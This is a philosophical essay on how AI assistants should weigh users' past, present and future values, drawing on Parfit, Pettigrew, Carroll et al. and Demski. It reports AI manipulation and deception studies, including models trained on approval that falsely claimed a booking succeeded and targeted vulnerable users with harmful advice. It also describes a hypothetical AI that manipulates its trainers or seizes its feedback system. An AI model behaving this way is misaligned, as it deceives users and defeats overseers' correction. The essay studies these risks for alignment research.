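In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to let him revoke the document.

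*Parfit and the Russians* explains that the story shows how Parfit's account of personal identity affects the concept of promising. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. But Parfit held that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character traits, and that this comes in degrees. The wife may therefore feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it.

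The husband's reasons for changing his mind matter. If he has learned that moneylenders took the land from peasants on a neighboring estate within a year, the document no longer serves the young man's purpose, and the young man would probably want to revise it. If the husband has simply grown used to the idea of being rich, the young man would call that corruption. The older man could answer that his younger self was naive, and there may be no further fact to settle the argument. The wife also can't wait for him to recover and thank her, as Jessica in effect thanked her clinicians when she kept her directive, because he isn't ill and his old ideals may never return.

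Maya could put her assistant in the wife's position by telling it to give a tenth of her salary to charity every month and to refuse if she ever asks it to stop. Ten years later she has a child and asks it to stop. She remembers the instruction and understands what she is giving up. The assistant should remind her of her reasons and might make her wait a week, but it would be hard to justify refusing forever. Maya has to live on the money, and her younger self gave the instruction knowing nothing about the life she now leads. This does let the younger Maya down, because she feared becoming a different sort of person, and a week's delay only protects her against a passing mood.

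### Experiences that change what one values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one we would like best. Her best-known example from ordinary life is having a first child. Paul thinks becoming a parent teaches people what parenthood is like, which they couldn't have learned from books or other people's children, and may also change their values. Before they choose, they can't know how good parenthood would be for them or assume that they will still judge it by their current values.

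Pettigrew has spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt. He has noticed that friends who become parents don't like their old friends any less, but time with their child matters more to them. He expects that if he adopted, his new values would suit his new life better than his current values would. That makes adopting look attractive, but any change that made a person easier to please would look attractive for the same reason.

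An assistant with data on thousands of similar people might predict fairly well whether Maya would be happy as a parent. But Paul argues that someone who makes such a personal decision from statistics about other people isn't choosing authentically. Paul suggests instead that a person can choose parenthood because she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become, or avoid it because she doesn't. The assistant can't have that desire in Maya's place, though it can tell her what other parents report.

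Ignoring future values also has risks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies Paul's argument to assistants and warns that an assistant that ties users to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. If it learns only from their past choices, it gives no weight to their future selves. In the paper's simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences lowered people's overall utility, and updating the AI's model of their values faster partly offset this loss. But if an assistant is itself changing what people value, faster updating also leads it to adopt the results of its own influence sooner.

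### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person as a group. In a blog post about the book, he describes himself as "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves". A committee can decide by taking a weighted average of its members' ratings of each option, and he thinks a person can do the same with her past, present and future selves. She then combines the averages with her current credences to find the option with the highest expected value.

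One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so conservation work suits her and police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. The ratings below, out of 10, are invented to fit this description, with a past self added who cared more about independence.

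| Career | Past self's rating | Present self's rating | Rating by the future self she would have in that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Police officer | 2 | 4 | 9 |

If Aneri gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3, conservation scores 0.6 + 4.8 + 2.4 = 7.8 and the police score 0.2 + 2.4 + 2.7 = 5.3. If she ignores her past self and gives her present self 0.1 and her future self 0.9, conservation scores 8 and the police score 8.5. But if she thinks there is a 30% chance that her values won't adapt and she will still rate police work at 4, her expected future rating of it drops to 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, and conservation scores higher whatever weights she chooses.

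The method assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another. Pettigrew discusses several ways to put different selves' ratings on a common scale, including a rule that sets each self's best outcome at one and its worst at zero. This rule would treat a self who is mildly bored by everything as if her feelings were as strong as those of a self who loves and hates things intensely.

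The main objection is that the theory doesn't say what the weights should be. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates it with Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign an irreversible agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. Fernando wants to sign now but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. But in Pettigrew's theory, rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so Fernando can justify either choice by picking suitable weights.

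Pettigrew would give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which favors signing. He would also give some weight to past selves whose sacrifices a person is now benefiting from, as Maya might if she were living on money she saved by going without holidays in her twenties. Burri replies with a reversed case, in which Fernanda wants the portraits now and knows that in retirement she will prefer to give to charity. Closeness favors the portraits, but it seems at least as reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

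Fernando's case may be persuasive partly because of the portraits. In the 2018 manuscript, his older self wanted to keep the money for his children, and it is much less obvious that a young man should prevent that. If our verdict changes with the merits of what the later self wants, then closeness doesn't fully explain it. Burri thinks this limits the theory's practical guidance, but still recommends the book on the grounds that no work in decision theory can do much better.

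An assistant would also need to know who sets the weights. If Maya sets them tonight, they will reflect her current judgment about how much her later selves matter. If the assistant sets them, it will be deciding how much her future judgments count against her present ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar question about whether AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments should follow the latest judgments, earlier ones or some combination.

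### A person whose evaluations can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI system that acts repeatedly and may change the person it serves along the way. The usual model for repeated decisions is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout.

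A dynamic-reward Markov decision process drops that last assumption. In symbols, it is M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the system can take
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, where a cognitive state θ includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a will move the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
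- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives to a step when she is in cognitive state θ.

Maya can therefore score the same step differently now than she would in two years. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the person's own judgment in every cognitive state they could reach.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him a conspiracy theory, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he returns to his natural state.

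| Bob's cognitive state | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's state at the start of that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because natural Bob hates it, but each one after that scores 100. Over two steps, influencing him gives −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps, influencing him gives 100 and leaving him alone gives 30. Over ten, the totals are 800 and 100. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start.

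Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. A system that scores steps this way and plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person could.

Their second example, the writer's curse, comes from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and score each further step −10. An assistant that serves the ambitious Derek will make him a poet and keep him one while he is miserable, whereas one that serves the Derek who would live that life won't motivate him to start.

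### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluations count. The table gives the policy each rule favors for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for Derek, who starts out ambitious.

| Objective | What it evaluates | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step, by the person's state at that step (θ_t) | Influence him, over three or more steps | Leave him alone |
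| Final | Every step, by the person's state at the end (θ_H) | Influence him | Make him a poet, then stop at the last step |
| Initial | Every step, by the person's state at the start (θ_0) | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural-shift | Each step, by the state the person would have been in without the AI | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained | As in real-time, but the person's states must evolve as they would without the AI | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
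| Myopic | Only the next step, by the person's present state | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | Every step, by one chosen state (θ*) | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | The whole policy, by every state the person could reach | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The real-time objective has people judge each experience by the values they hold at the time, which sounds humane. It fails in Bob's case because it counts the later gains from converting him as outweighing the initial loss, and so favors his conversion. Video and article recommenders that learn from clicks are similar, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

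The argument for the final objective is that people often judge things better in hindsight. But the objective counts only the judgment of the person's final self, so influencing Bob scores higher even in a single step, at +100 against +10. In Derek's case, the assistant makes him live as a poet for as long as possible, then releases him at the last step so that his ambition returns and he approves of the whole miserable career. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings is similar to this objective in one respect, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have changed what they think.

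A system that uses only Bob's initial evaluations protects natural Bob, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one. If he happens to abandon those beliefs, it will convert him back. This is lock-in, where the system entrenches whichever preferences it learned first. Asking Bob again every year may not help, because he will repeat the views the system has maintained.

The initial objective can also lead an assistant to change the preferences it is meant to serve. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so the assistant frightens him about dehydration until his target is three. He now drinks two units, which his original self would score a perfect 0. But the anxious Charlie scores it −5, down from the −1 he gave his original situation.

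The natural-shift objective uses the evaluations a person would have reached without the assistant, so it allows her values to change. But her natural development may not be good for her, and the objective gives the assistant no reason to help her improve on it. Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the objective favors making him a poet.

Under the constrained objective, the assistant may not influence how the person's evaluations change over time at all. This would rule out much teaching and therapy, which people seek in order to change. In most of the examples, the assistant can comply only by doing nothing.

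A myopic assistant can't plan to change Bob for the sake of later rewards, but it can still do harm. Clickbait scores well now but leaves the reader disillusioned afterward, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't take that into account. Myopia is also hard to verify. A recommender that picks whichever video it predicts will keep users subscribed longest can come to act like a long-term planner if its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results.

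The privileged objective treats one cognitive state as correct and uses it throughout. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example, as is any proposal to follow only a person's reflective judgment. Someone has to choose the privileged state, and people who disagree about values will choose differently. Even a good choice can lead the assistant to move the person away from that state, as when Derek's ambition counts in favor of a life that destroys that ambition.

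### Why unanimity often leaves only inaction

The last objective avoids choosing among selves by requiring all of them to agree. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state that the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ, and π_noop is the policy of never acting. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another.

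Doing nothing always passes, because each policy is judged against doing nothing, but other policies may fail. Over three steps, natural Bob gives inaction 30 points. If the system shows him even one conspiracy theory, he gives the result at most −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, so he vetoes it. Influenced Bob gives inaction −300 and would welcome a change, but one veto is enough to reject a policy. The problem gets worse as the number of possible selves grows, because each of them has a veto, including selves who would exist only if the assistant acted.

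Sometimes a person's present and possible future selves agree. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and would later be glad to have chosen whichever career it was. But the present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think either career is better than staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage either one.

Unanimity doesn't guarantee good treatment, however. It permits the assistant to frighten Charlie about dehydration, since drinking two units is better than one under every target he might have. Carroll and colleagues find this result hard to assess. Part of the difficulty is that their model scores what happens in each cognitive state but has no direct way to represent how Charlie feels about someone moving him between states.

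Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. Doing nothing can also be a serious failure. If Maya asks for help becoming less afraid of her manager, an assistant that waits for the approval of all her possible future selves will probably never start.

### The same numbers, a different story

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective is right for every case. They argue mainly by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. When she is energized, she scores a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she is tired.

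These are Bob's numbers exactly. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana. But an objective that sees only the states, actions, probabilities and scores must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. (The nudge could be wrong as well, if Diana has good reason to want some peace.)

An obvious reply is that the two cases look the same only because the model leaves out that conspiracy theories are false and that exercise gives Diana energy without deceiving her. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they think real systems will always have one, because nobody can learn everything morally relevant about a person and record it as scores. Their argument therefore shows less about whether a right answer exists than about whether a general formula could find it.

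They also doubt that scores from different selves should be added together. Natural Bob could object that if he had known how the system would add the scores, he would have scored his conversion −10,000 to prevent it. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have any reason to stop. Real people don't negotiate with their future selves like this, but the example shows that the total depends heavily on a scale nobody has justified.

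Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People have no agreed theory of how to help a friend whose values are changing, but they often do so in ways that the friend and others find acceptable. An assistant might do the same without a provably best objective. Its designers would still have to choose between making it so cautious that it rarely helps and relying on contestable judgments about which changes are good.

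### Judging from the final self

Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. The assistant tries to improve the person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, but only through policies that satisfy several constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement. Let τ be everything that happens up to time T, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at that time. D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she then is with what happened, and it is high if she thinks that some readily available alternative would have been better. The constraint is:

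D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

where ε_refl is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate.

This constraint relies on the person's later judgment rather than her reflective judgment, despite its name. Unlike the final objective, it doesn't reward the assistant for making her more enthusiastic than it requires. But the assistant can still meet the constraint by changing the person who will judge its actions. For example, once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he is satisfied with how he became one, so converting him meets the constraint.

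The constraint handles Derek's case better if T falls while he is a poet, since he will then regret what the assistant did. If T falls just after the assistant has released him and his ambition has returned, he may endorse it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on the date, and mention judging over a longer period as an alternative. Maya might be pleased with the new firm after two years but regret it after ten, when she notices that some friends have stopped calling.

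In some cases, a person will regret whichever option she chooses. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write the novel she has been planning for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will fall short of them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. A strict limit on dissatisfaction would prevent an assistant from helping her either write the book or drop it.

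Kanwal and Tran's other constraints must provide much of the protection. Epistemic integrity forbids an assistant from acting in ways expected to increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend, which would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false. Bounded influence limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from a baseline, such as how they would have developed without the assistant or with a human tutor. This is the main protection when no false belief is involved, as when an assistant gradually gets Maya to enjoy work more than her friends. It depends heavily on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention works poorly if the person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They leave open which baseline to use and how large the limits should be.

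Economists and lawyers have debated a similar test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew's *Nudging for Changing Selves* takes up a concern that L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised in 2019, that a person may approve of a nudge afterward only because it led her into an experience that changed her values. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew instead requires that the person judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

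Asking both selves protects Bob and can still allow a nudge for Diana, who doesn't want one when she is tired. Pettigrew says each self should judge by her overall values, which give some weight to what her other selves care about. If tired Diana gives her energized self's scores a weight of 0.4, a nudge scores 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20 and being left alone scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. She therefore accepts the nudge, and so does her energized self if it gives the tired one the same weight. Bob gives a conspiracy-theorist self a weight of only 0.05, so he scores the conversion at −90 and being left alone at 4.5, and he still refuses.

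This separates the two cases by what each person thinks of who they would become. Carroll and colleagues suspect that it counts the same thing twice, since Bob's −100 may already include his opinion of conspiracy theorists. They are probably right that an assistant couldn't separate the two by watching how people behave, but it can ask. Diana can say when she isn't tired whether she wants nudges when she is, and Maya can say before she signs whether she would mind becoming someone who doesn't miss her friends. If she would, that counts against the job now, however happy the assistant expects her to be there. She will find it much harder to answer the same question about having a child because, if Paul is right, she can't yet know enough about the mother she would become to say how much that mother's opinion should count.

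## When the assistant has shaped the judgment

Maya's answers help her assistant only if it learns something new from them. After two years of its advice, both what she wants in the morning and what she says she would mind becoming may partly reflect what it has been telling her. If the assistant defers to those answers, it may be deferring to its own earlier advice.

### Persi and the coin

Patrick Maher published a simple case of persuasion in 1992, and Briggs works through the numbers. Your friend Persi, a magician, will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so eloquent that you will believe him completely either way. By Reflection, your current credence in heads, given that you will later be certain of heads, should be 1. That is too high, because you know now that he may be guessing.

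If Persi says "heads", there is a 0.9 chance that he knows, a 0.05 chance that he guessed right and a 0.05 chance that he guessed wrong, so his word justifies a credence of 0.95. You will have a credence of 1, so your expected error D is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Distorted Reflection subtracts this from your later credence, which leaves 0.95.

In a second version, Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but you will be too charmed to take this into account. Nine times out of ten he will speak slowly and your certainty will be justified. The other time he will speak quickly and you should stay at 0.5, so you will be overconfident by 0.5. D is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, as before. The correction is the same whether you expect a small error every time or a large error occasionally.

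### A persuader with something to gain

Persi's eloquence does little harm in Briggs's example because he is usually well informed and doesn't care what you believe. Suppose instead that he is selling tickets that pay out if the coin landed heads. You will still become certain of heads whenever he says "heads", but how reliable that certainty is depends on how willing he is to lie to make a sale.

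| What Persi does | Credence in heads that your later certainty justifies | D |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth if he knows, and guesses if he doesn't | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Tells the truth if he knows, and says "heads" if he doesn't | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Has a 20% chance of saying "heads" whatever he knows, and otherwise behaves as in the first row | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Always says "heads" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An assistant can be in the salesman's position. Its developer may profit when users agree with it, since satisfied users keep their subscriptions, and may train the next version on users' approval. But the assistant also decides whether to defer. Deferring to a judgment it has shaped would be like Persi talking you into believing "heads" and then becoming more confident because you agreed with him.

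Suppose the assistant is 70% confident that Maya would do well at the firm where people work until nine. If it gives her the facts and keeps its opinion to itself, there is an 80% chance she will accept the job if she would do well there, and a 20% chance if she wouldn't. Her yes then raises the assistant's confidence to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%. If it argues hard for the job first, those chances become 95% and 90%, and her yes raises its confidence only to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.27), or about 71%. Arguing increases the chance that she agrees from 62% to about 94%, but makes her agreement almost worthless as evidence.

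The problem is worse with values. Persi can't change how the coin landed by persuading you, and you can look at the coin to check. If the assistant persuades Maya that evenings with friends are a waste of time, she will stop missing them, and she will be telling the truth when she says so. She has nothing like the coin to check her new view against, so an objection to what the assistant did has to be about how it changed her mind.

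### How far an AI can move people

Language models can be persuasive on either side of a question. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model told to argue for or against it. Around nine in ten of the theories were false.

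The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The sizes of the two effects were not significantly different. The standard version had similar effects. In both experiments, participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative, although the paper reports the opposite pattern for conversations pooled across all four experiments.

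If a model can move someone about as far toward a falsehood as away from one, the fact that it convinced her is weak evidence that it is right. But arguing against a conspiracy theory was more effective in some respects. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguing in favor. And when the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate claims, arguing for the conspiracy raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.

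An honesty rule therefore helps, but a selection of true facts can also mislead people. Maya's assistant could accurately describe the new firm's salary, training and low turnover but leave out the hours. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues compared four newer models. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, while the other three usually promoted them as instructed. All four models now have successors, so the comparison mainly shows that developers can build models that resist such instructions.

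### What approval measures

A developer may take users' later approval of an assistant as a sign that it served them well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small language models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book travel, and the booking failed without the user seeing the error. The model learned to say the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove such conversations from the training data, the first model learned to talk users out of traveling instead.

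In a setting that resembled therapy, most simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. Even when those few were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. This is a reason to be wary of an assistant's assurance that it is doing what its principal would want on reflection.

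The study involved no real users, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that real users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, in addition to the 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than the average for rated conversations when a conversation had at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions, and this was true for each of the three kinds.

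The pattern changed where there were signs that the distortion had happened. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't really theirs. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it. People can regret a message they sent, but someone who still holds a false belief sees no reason to regret acting on it. In the December sample, about 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that users had adopted and acted on a false belief, and most of those users showed continued belief. If Maya's assistant wrongly assures her that her bonus is safe, she may wake up pleased that it sent the letter and remain pleased until payday, when the bonus doesn't arrive.

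These ratings are weak evidence about cause. Users rate whole conversations, those who give ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The incentive for developers may also be weaker than the ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which responses people will favor. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring reply did not much change how often the assistant did so.

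In its summary of the study, Anthropic estimates that conversations with the potential to severely distort a user's beliefs were rare, at about 1 in 1,300. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Anthropic also stresses that these users took an active part, asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepting the answer. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought.

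More recent data suggest that most people keep a good deal of control. Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups study its usage data. One of them, a Stanford laboratory, analyzed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In over half of them, people delegated tasks that affected others or would be hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. This is reassuring about Maya's letter if she edits the draft, but less so if she sets the direction by asking the assistant to confirm that her manager is a bully.

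### An AI that trusts all of its future feedback

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski shows how the same problem could arise in an AI system designed to accept correction. By his definition, Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that she would adopt it if she learned what it was.

An AI that obeys Reflection perfectly already believes whatever it expects to believe after thinking for longer, and whatever it expects later versions of itself to believe after people have retrained them. Suppose it is also good at predicting what its trainers will teach it. If they will conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it will already believe this on Tuesday and shut down. If they will instead tell it on Wednesday to shut down immediately, it will spend Tuesday making any appropriate preparations and wait for the instruction.

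Demski compares this to a phone call from the future, since the trainers benefit from corrections they haven't made yet but predictably would. In a narrow sense this also solves the problem of fully updated deference, because the AI doesn't stop deferring once it has learned what people want. It treats what they will teach it as correct, so good predictions lead it to act on their corrections sooner.

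But the AI does not distinguish between feedback that people give freely and feedback it has engineered. Suppose it predicts that if it manipulated its trainers, they would approve of the manipulation afterward. Being trained on their approval would lead it to believe that the manipulation was right. Since it endorses its future beliefs, it believes this now and goes ahead. It could reason the same way about seizing control of the feedback system and sending itself praise. Demski concludes that in practice such an AI would not be open to correction at all.

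Maya's assistant could make a smaller version of this mistake. Say it predicts a 60% chance that she will approve of holding the letter if it just tells her about the bonus, and a 95% chance if it also spends an hour encouraging her doubts about finding another job. An assistant that counts all later approval equally will choose the second plan because of the extra approval the plan itself would produce.

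Demski proposes that the AI endorse its future beliefs selectively, according to how legitimate it judges the process behind them to be. When it considers a plan that involves manipulating people, it can still predict what they would say afterward, but it doesn't treat their verdict as evidence, so their approval doesn't count in the plan's favor. The AI still acts early on corrections it expects from ordinary feedback.

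He warns against simply building an AI to maximize people's endorsement, because the AI would probably find odd cases where people endorse things they shouldn't. He uses "legitimacy" to mean the standard people are trying to meet when they decide what to endorse, and they can be wrong about whether something meets it.

### What makes a process legitimate

The AI must then be able to recognize a legitimate process. Demski lists dozens of features that might count toward legitimacy. An argument gains legitimacy from being valid, having few and credible assumptions, and facing no equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. It also matters whether the people who produced it were trying to find the truth or defending a conclusion they had already chosen, and whether it has survived serious attempts to disprove it. Some features are social, such as a fair trial, a democratic vote, or many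 relevant people having had the chance to object. Demski suspects no short theory covers all of this, so he expects people and AI systems to improve their understanding of legitimacy together over time.

Maya could apply some of these standards herself by asking the assistant to argue as hard for staying as it did for leaving. If she is convinced by whichever case she heard last, her conviction is better evidence of the assistant's skill at persuasion than of the job's merits.

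Demski wants a standard that corrects itself, so that an AI with a roughly accurate idea of legitimacy will use it to reach a better one. One commenter on the post doubts that legitimacy can guide an AI this way, because people have conflicting ideas of it, and someone who starts from one idea may reach a conclusion that someone who starts from another would reject. For example, Maya may feel that a decision is truly hers only if she makes it alone, and also that she shouldn't trust a decision until she has tested it on people who disagree. Her weekend with friends violates the first standard and satisfies the second. Whichever standard she follows for several years, she may come to rely on it more and more.

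The commenter doesn't dismiss the idea, but thinks people must settle conflicts among their standards using those same standards, making choices that seem legitimate at each step and accepting that slightly different starting points may lead to different results. This approach seems right for an assistant too. Lying to Maya about her contract violates nearly any standard she might hold, so the assistant doesn't need a complete theory to rule it out. Where her standards conflict, as they do about the weekend with friends, it should ask her which one she wants to use. Demski concedes that an AI could still cause a catastrophe if its idea of legitimacy ruled out many forms of manipulation but missed a few.

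In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Designers therefore have to make sure that an AI neither causes illegitimate changes nor prevents legitimate ones.

In related writing, Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something his friend hears in it, so he goes to concerts and listens carefully until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what is wrong in Elsa's case. Ammann suggests the difference is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have stopped or changed course at any time. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz through videos that a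 recommendation system keeps showing, and this case falls somewhere between the other two.

Demski's list is mostly about the quality of the reasoning, while Ammann's suggestion is about who controls the process. A user who keeps asking an assistant to confirm that her neighbors are spying on her may be in full control and could stop whenever she likes, but she is reasoning badly. A friend who interrupts Maya with a sound argument she didn't ask for takes some control of the conversation but improves her reasoning. The quality of the reasoning seems to deserve more weight on questions of fact. Control matters more when someone is deciding what kind of person to become, because there may be no fact to discover by reasoning well.

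Illegitimate influence is also hard to recognize from the outside. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harm of the process, which bypasses a person's reasoning even if the attempt fails, from the harm of the outcome. In nine studies at Google DeepMind, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read information cards that favored one side, and others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive anyone in the other.

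In the conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers asked for them, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Yet both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. The results were different for money and health. On health, for example, only the version instructed to use these tactics led more people to switch sides than the cards did. The stakes were also low, since the researchers had invented the investment funds and supplements.

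The findings suggest that a developer can't estimate how much an assistant manipulates people by counting how many change their minds, or estimate its influence by counting manipulative phrases. Even the better-behaved version had a goal that participants didn't know about, and a transcript of polite, accurate messages may not reveal such a goal.

### Asking whether she would endorse the process now

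Perhaps an assistant can leave the question of legitimacy to its principal, and so doesn't need a theory of it. It could count her later judgment only if she would now endorse the process that will produce it. This rule gives the right answer about Persi, since nobody who wants the truth about a coin would agree to believe him whether or not he had seen it. It would also exclude the judgment Maya reaches after the hour of work on her doubts, if she would object to that work tonight.

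The rule works well for most education. A student who enrolls in a law course can endorse reading both sides and defending her view against critics without knowing what she will conclude about the death penalty. She can then trust her conclusion more than her present opinion. But suppose a man grew up in a closed community that taught him never to read anything by outsiders. If he later reads such books and changes his mind, an assistant following the rule would ignore his new opinion because his earlier self would have rejected the process. This is Ammann's second error, preventing a legitimate change. Asking what he would have endorsed after more reflection only brings back the problem of choosing among ways to reflect.

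Whether someone endorses therapy can depend on when she is asked. Maya might see a therapist because she wants to be less afraid of her manager, and eventually conclude that the job was never the main problem. She endorsed the process, so this conclusion counts under the rule even though she didn't foresee it. But if her assistant had asked her after a painful session, she might have called therapy a waste of money. Someone with severe depression may reject any treatment as pointless, then be glad she had it once she recovers. It would be better to ask people when they can assess the process calmly, as Jessica did when she wrote her directive.

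An antidepressant can change what someone cares about without giving her any reasons, so most of Demski's criteria don't apply to it. The change seems acceptable because she understood what she was taking and can stop if she doesn't like the effects.

Flattery is the hardest of these cases for the rule. Few people would agree to let an assistant flatter them into a decision, but many would agree to "encouragement" or "support", and the assistant could use either word for the same messages. Some people would agree even if it were called flattery. Suppose Maya says, "Tell me I'm right to resign. I need to hear it." She has endorsed the process, and she may have a good reason, such as needing the courage to carry out a decision she has already made. But her consent doesn't make her later confidence evidence that she will find another job, just as hiring Persi to convince you that the coin landed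 heads wouldn't change how it landed.

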